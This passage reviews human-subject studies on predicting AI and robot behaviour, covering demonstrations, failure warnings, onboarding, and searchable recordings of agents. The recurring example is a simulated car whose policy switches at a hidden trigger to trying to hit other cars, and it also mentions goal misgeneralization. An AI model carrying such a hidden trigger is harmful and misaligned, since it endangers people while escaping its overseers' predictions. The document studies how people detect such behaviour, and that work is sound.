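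The demonstrations that were most informative to an ideal learner did not help people more than the least informative ones. Among 54 participants, those who saw the most informative set answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw the least informative set, a difference that could be noise. People also rated the ideal learner's most informative demonstrations as the least informative. Participants saw only two or three examples, and an ideal learner learns far more from each one by comparing the robot's route with alternatives that would never occur to a person.

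Across this experiment and a second one with 108 people, participants were right in 89% of easy layouts, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones. In an easy layout, many different rewards lead to the same route, so a rough idea of the reward is enough to predict it. In a hard layout, a small error about the penalty for mud changes the predicted route. In the second experiment, demonstrations with less visual clutter and fewer irrelevant changes between them raised accuracy in hard layouts from 31% to 45%.

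*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) chose demonstrations based on what a person would expect the robot to do. Its algorithm tracks the reward functions that the person might still think the robot has and works out the route each would produce. It then shows the demonstration that should rule out the most reward functions.

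With 216 participants, this approach raised accuracy in hard layouts from 37% to 44% but lowered it in easy ones from 90% to 83%. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The surprising demonstrations also took more mental effort, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the early ones differed too much from what people expected. The result supports the principle for difficult predictions, but shows that an informative example helps only if people can work out what it means.

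Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, studied a later version that tested each learner between demonstrations and used wrong answers to choose what to show next. They scored predictions by regret, the reward of the robot's best route minus the reward of the route the person predicted. Average regret in new layouts was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with a fixed sequence of demonstrations, a reduction of 43%. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks. The groups typically received the same number of demonstrations and tests, so extra material does not explain the benefit. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between groups.

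Showing people mistakes might also help, because a mistake makes a wrong belief explicit. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) took common wrong answers from earlier participants and asked people to explain and correct them. Other participants predicted the robot's route, with or without explaining their reasoning. The groups, 39 people in total, did not differ significantly, either immediately or about a day later, when 30 of them returned. Narayan suggests that the wrong examples and the explanations helped people remember the policy, but the only evidence is a small change in the averages. People who reasoned mainly about rewards and penalties generally predicted best, though some of the groups who reasoned in other ways had only one or two members.

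In all of these teaching studies, the robot followed the best route for a known reward in every layout, so someone who worked out the reward could predict its behaviour in any layout. But a trained network's goal may misgeneralize, and then someone with a correct belief about the intended reward would make wrong predictions.

### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who knows a system's weaknesses can also describe them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Their 225 participants looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the warnings.

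The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 general items, 2 of 5 items from one weak group and 1 of 5 from another. In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Participants knew about the weak groups only if they saw the warnings, which appeared on every item from those groups.

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker, where the AI's wrong answers misled people who had no warning, while those with a warning did about as well as people working alone.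 Warnings made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

For the hotel reviews, people made little use of the warnings, even though these predicted the AI's failures well. The question had only two answers, so someone could have accepted the AI's answer on the general items and reversed it on every item with a warning. This would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 22, or 73%, and even people who saw the warnings averaged less than that.

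The study measured people's final answers, not their predictions of the AI, and the warnings covered the same groups that appeared in the test. So it doesn't show whether someone who knows that an AI does poorly on short reviews can predict how well it will do on another unusual kind of review.

### Finding the cases in the first place

All these methods pass on knowledge about a policy, so someone must have that knowledge or a way to find it. A developer can't warn users about a weakness that nobody has discovered, and machine teaching requires knowing the reward that the robot actually follows. Summaries need a simulator that produces situations that reveal how the policy behaves.

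Comparing two CoinRun agents that trained only on ordinary levels may not help, even if the simulator can move the coin, because both may have learned to run right. An agent trained with coins in random places would soon act differently from them on a level where the coin has been moved, but a developer who trains such an agent probably already suspects that the coin's position matters.

Searching for disagreements is easier than writing warnings, because nobody has to know in advance which situations will produce a disagreement. But finding a rare difference still takes many trials. If two policies behave differently in one level out of 1,000, 100 random levels have a 9.5% chance of including such a level, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. If the generator never produces such a level, random trials will never find one, though a user who can choose the test might think of one.

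An incomplete list of weaknesses may also mislead people about the weaknesses it leaves out. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who were given warnings tended to rely more on the AI for items that had no warning. This was sensible in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of those items. If the AI had also failed on a third kind of review that the developers had missed, the lack of a warning would have encouraged people to accept its mistakes.

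## Whether asking, testing and feedback improve predictions

A user who can choose what to look at may find a weakness that the developer missed. Researchers call many such arrangements interactive, but the word covers three activities that help, and fail, for different reasons:

- Choosing what to see. The user searches recordings of the agent and can skip situations they already understand. This doesn't help if they look only for what they expect to find, or if nobody recorded the situation that matters.
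- Changing the situation. The user removes an obstacle or moves an object and watches what the agent does. This can separate features that usually occur together, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun. But the user has to guess which feature to change, and the result may not hold elsewhere.
- Predicting first, then seeing the answer. The user has to commit to a prediction, so a mistake is hard to overlook. But if a wrong belief gives the right answer in every practice case, the feedback will strengthen that belief.

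### Searching recordings of an agent

Amitai, Amir and Avni, in *ASQ-IT*, let people search for clips of an agent by describing the behaviour they want to see. This is the study in which a simulated car switched to a second policy at a hidden trigger. The search system works as follows:

1. It runs the agent in a simulator and stores the recordings.
2. For every frame, it notes which of a fixed set of descriptions apply, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". An expert picks these descriptions in advance.
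3. The user selects from menus how the clip should start and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between.
4. The system translates these choices into a logical formula and searches the recordings for stretches that satisfy it.
5. It shows up to four matching clips at random, and the user can load more.

Suppose a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, get out from behind it at some point, and finish in lane 4. The formula is:

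lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F(G(lane 4))

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on", so the last part requires the clip to end in lane 4. The notation is a form of linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. The software finds a match by reading a recording forwards to the end of a suitable stretch, then backwards to its beginning. Users see only the menus, which allow 30,000 different searches for the driving task.

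Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the system. They recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants answered six questions with four options each, such as which search would produce a given clip. On four of the questions, about 90% of answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants also did better than guessing on the other two. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint. The study shows that people can learn to query the system, but it did not test whether they could predict what the car would do.

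### Thirteen people and a hidden trigger

In the second study, the car tried to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for this trigger. Eight used the search system, and five watched a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary of 40 clips.

After a warm-up with a different agent, participants watched two clips of the change, suggested possible triggers, and used their system to check them. They scored 3 points for naming the exact trigger, 2 for listing it among several possibilities, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for anything else.

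| | Search system (8 people) | Fixed summary (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The groups are far too small to establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for the search system. If five correct answers were distributed at random among 13 people, the group of eight would get at least four of them about 32% of the time.

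The scoring also makes the fixed summaries look more harmful than they were. Three of the five people who used them scored 2 points for their first suggestions. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so none of the three could keep their 2 points, and two dropped to 1.

The sessions give a better idea of why searching might help. In the warm-up, participants had to pick the trigger from a list of four. People with the search system looked up the options one by one until they found the right one. People with the fixed summary had to wait for a relevant clip to come up and mostly chose the option they had seen most often. In the main task, three of the five replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one.

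Six of the eight people who searched changed their confidence in a way the researchers considered justified. Of these six, two became more confident after finding the right trigger, and four became less confident because they had to revise their ideas or realized they hadn't found the exact answer. Another person became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes.

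Three of the five people with fixed summaries also lost confidence because they couldn't find clips that would test their ideas. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence."

### Confirming and discriminating tests

A partly correct belief is easy to confirm by accident. Suppose a user has seen the car lose control twice, both times in lane 2 and above another car. They think there is a 60% chance that being above a car is enough in any lane, and a 40% chance that the car must also be in lane 2. They can search for either of two situations:

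| Search | Chance of losing control if any lane is enough | Chance if it must be lane 2 | Belief in "any lane" after seeing it lose control | Belief after seeing it drive normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a car in lane 2 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Above a car in lane 3 | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |

These invented chances are not 0% or 100% because a clip may end too soon or show odd driving for another reason. The search in lane 2 will probably show the car losing control again. The user may then feel surer of "any lane", but the result is equally likely under both explanations, so their belief should stay at 60%. If they instead search in lane 3 and accept the explanation that better fits the result, they will be right 90% of the time.

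A search can be useful even when the user expects a "yes". If the user also suspected that the car's speed was the real trigger, the search in lane 2 could count against that idea. A test is discriminating if the explanations the user still considers possible predict different results.

One participant in the trigger study, A3, worked in much this way. A3 first searched for clips of the car in lane 2 above another car and saw it begin to lose control. A3 then searched for the car above another car without naming a lane, but most of the clips still came from lane 2, so this hardly tested whether the lane mattered. Next, A3 specified other lanes for the start and end of the clip, and checked whether being in lane 2 was enough on its own. A3 reached the right answer, and their confidence rose from 5 to 6 out of 7.

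People may not appreciate tests that challenge their beliefs. In pilot sessions for the study of erroneous examples, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already thought. If designers use these ratings to choose which tests to offer, they may remove the most useful ones.

### What recordings leave out

During the warm-up, A3 asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to challenge the car and perhaps see it crash. The experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the search. Such searches can mislead users about how often an agent succeeds. If the car tries to move from lane 4 to lane 1 100 times and crashes 30 times, a search for clips that start in lane 4 and end in lane 1 will return only successes. To see the crashes, the user has to search without specifying where the clip ends.

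Searching also cannot show what an agent would do in a situation that nobody has run. If a search finds nothing, the agent may avoid the behaviour, or it may never have had the opportunity. In the usability study, people wanted to see how the car would react to obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. The menus did not include these, and adding them would have helped only if the simulator had produced such scenes.

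### Letting people set up the situation

Users who control the simulator can create a situation instead of relying on recordings. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let 24 people do this while learning how three simulated robots behave. One was a rescue robot that avoided a pond and dealt with tasks in a fixed order: fire, debris, patient, hospital. A user could, for example, remove the fire and see which way the robot would go.

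Each participant got 25 examples for each of three robots, with each example showing what the robot did in one state. An algorithm chose all the examples for one robot, the participant chose them for another, and for the third the participant could mix the two methods. The researchers varied the order of the methods. Participants also took quizzes but got no feedback, so the study tested the effect of choosing examples, not of correction.

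Participants then took an exam with 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do next. Half the questions used random states and half used states the researchers picked. Average accuracy was 75%. The rescue robot and a robot that moved between doors each had four possible actions, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

How the examples were chosen had no statistically significant effect on how well people predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or ranked the robots' objectives (p = 0.22). It did affect how people felt about learning (p = 0.049), and 92% thought it was important to be able to set up their own examples.

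The largest reported difference was for a recycling robot that picked items off a conveyor belt. People who could mix examples they chose themselves with examples chosen by an algorithm were right 90% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only an algorithm's choices. Each group had just eight people, and the groups differed in more than whether people could choose examples. The group that couldn't choose saw examples from an older algorithm, while the mixed group saw examples from the researchers' own. The algorithms' examples also came in runs of five consecutive steps, whereas people choosing for themselves could look at 25 unrelated states.

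Qian and Unhelkar found that people who chose every example themselves did about as well as those who combined their own choices with an algorithm's. This suggests that people can find useful examples without an algorithm's help, at least for robots with a few clear priorities, though it may not be true of more complicated systems. In a study by Arora and colleagues, people edited hotel reviews and saw a classifier respond to hundreds of texts, but still couldn't reliably predict its outputs. In the study by Liu, Lai and Tan, being able to change a defendant's details did not make people's judgements more accurate on either ordinary or shifted cases.

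The robot that moved between doors was the hardest for many participants, although it had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. The door robot sometimes drove backwards, which people didn't expect. A user who never imagines a robot reversing has no reason to set up an example that would show it.

### Learning when to rely on a model

Some organizations train staff before they work with an AI system, a practice researchers call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a version based on practice and correction. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could leave any question to a simulated AI. The passages covered 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose whether the AI would always be right or always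 be wrong.

Fifty people were each given nine teaching questions on different topics. For each one, they either answered it or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two related questions and a list of typical words from similar passages, and wrote a rule for when to trust the AI. In the test, they answered 15 new questions without feedback. They could reread their rules but couldn't see what the AI would answer, so leaving a question to it meant predicting that it would do better than they would.

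Another 50 people were not taught but could see the AI's answers during the test. The two groups did about equally well overall, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. On the questions they answered themselves, the taught group scored 67.6 and the other group 57.6.

That gain doesn't show that the taught group could predict the AI. The AI was right on 7 of each person's 15 questions, so someone who handed it questions at random would get about 46.7% of those right. The taught group got 50.7%, and the difference is within the margin of error of 4.7 points. They may have kept the questions they found easy and handed over the rest, without knowing much about where the AI was strong.

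Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as trusting the AI on "people" when it was good only on musicians. Those with the right rules often failed to follow them. They still scored 9 points higher overall than the rest, but they may also have been more careful or better readers. A third group practised on questions chosen by a different method, without the related questions and word lists, and only 14 of its 50 members wrote the right rules. Practice with correction therefore seems to teach more when people also get help seeing which other cases an example applies to.

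### Onboarding with a real model

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced the handwritten rules with automatically generated ones in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software looks for groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. One description was of clear, uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, a person answers an example question, learns whether they and the AI were right, then reads the group's description and advice on whether to use the AI for such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

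People judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. Each condition had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the model | 77.2% |
| Practice and feedback, without descriptions | 80.4% |
| Practice, feedback and descriptions | 82.6% |
| No practice, but advice on each test image | 81.4% |
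| Full onboarding and advice on each test image | 79.9% |

Only the full onboarding without later advice was significantly better than giving people the model with no lessons (p = 0.042). The 3.2-point gain in the group that practised without descriptions could be noise, and so could the 2.2-point difference between that group and the fully onboarded one. Their lessons also covered different groups of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

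When people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, they did about as well with onboarding (74.4% correct) as without it (75.0%). The model was far better at these questions than people, who got 52.8% right on their own. Its explanations also often indicated uncertainty, so people may already have had a good idea of when to doubt it.

Mozannar and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final answers, which may not reflect what they learned about the model, because someone can correctly predict that the AI will fail and still not know the answer. In the 2025 study *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, people learned about patterns in a language model's failures, and the researchers then measured how well they could anticipate where it was prone to error. Teaching improved this ability but not the accuracy of the person and the model together.

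### Practice at predicting

To measure what practice adds, researchers have to compare people who predict and get feedback with people who spend the same effort only watching. The 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which people learned the routes of two simulated robots, comes closest to this comparison. One group received the full method, which combined practice with extra demonstrations chosen to correct each person's mistakes. A middle group watched the ordinary demonstrations, took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route whenever they answered wrongly.

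With 68 people in each group, average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method. The group given tests and feedback averaged 31% less regret than the group given demonstrations alone, but it did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

People can also get frustrated when they are told about a mistake but get no further help. For the harder robot, the group taught this way rated the teaching as less usable than the group that only watched (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and several people wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

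Newer studies don't settle the question. All three groups in Narayan's study got feedback on their answers, so it compares ways of practising but can't show whether practice helps. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), people taught a robot by demonstration, and some received feedback explaining the robot's behaviour as they taught. Those who received it predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately than those who didn't, but were no more certain of their predictions. The feedback helped them decide what to teach next, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of practising predictions either.

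### Whether the gains survive a shift

Lee and colleagues tested people on new layouts, but the layouts posed no difficulty for the robots' policies. The traffic-light lessons and test images came from the same collection, and Qian and Unhelkar drew their exam questions from the same simulated environments as their examples.

The 2021 onboarding study comes closest to testing a shift to new situations, because its nine teaching questions left out two of the 11 topics. The table compares the scores of people who had the lessons with the scores of people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

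| | Taught, nine covered topics | Not taught, same topics | Taught, two omitted topics | Not taught, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 56.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Questions left to the AI | 51.4 | 57.8 | 43.0 | 56.7 |

On questions they left to the AI, people who had the lessons scored 8 points lower on omitted topics than on covered ones, while the other group scored about the same on both. The lessons may have misled people about the omitted topics, but there were few such questions and the difference was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues also set the AI's ability on each topic at random, so knowing that it was good on music and bad on soccer couldn't help people predict how it would do on a topic the lessons had skipped. In a fairer test, the AI might fail on every sport, and people might be taught about soccer and tennis and then tested on hockey.

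Practice on ordinary cases could even make people more confident in situations where their predictions are wrong. Suppose someone practises on clips in which the car never meets its trigger, and correctly predicts normal driving all 20 times. A standard rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, puts their chance of being right next time at 21/22, or about 95%. That estimate is reasonable for another clip of the same kind, but when the car is in lane 2 above another car, a prediction of normal driving will almost always be wrong.
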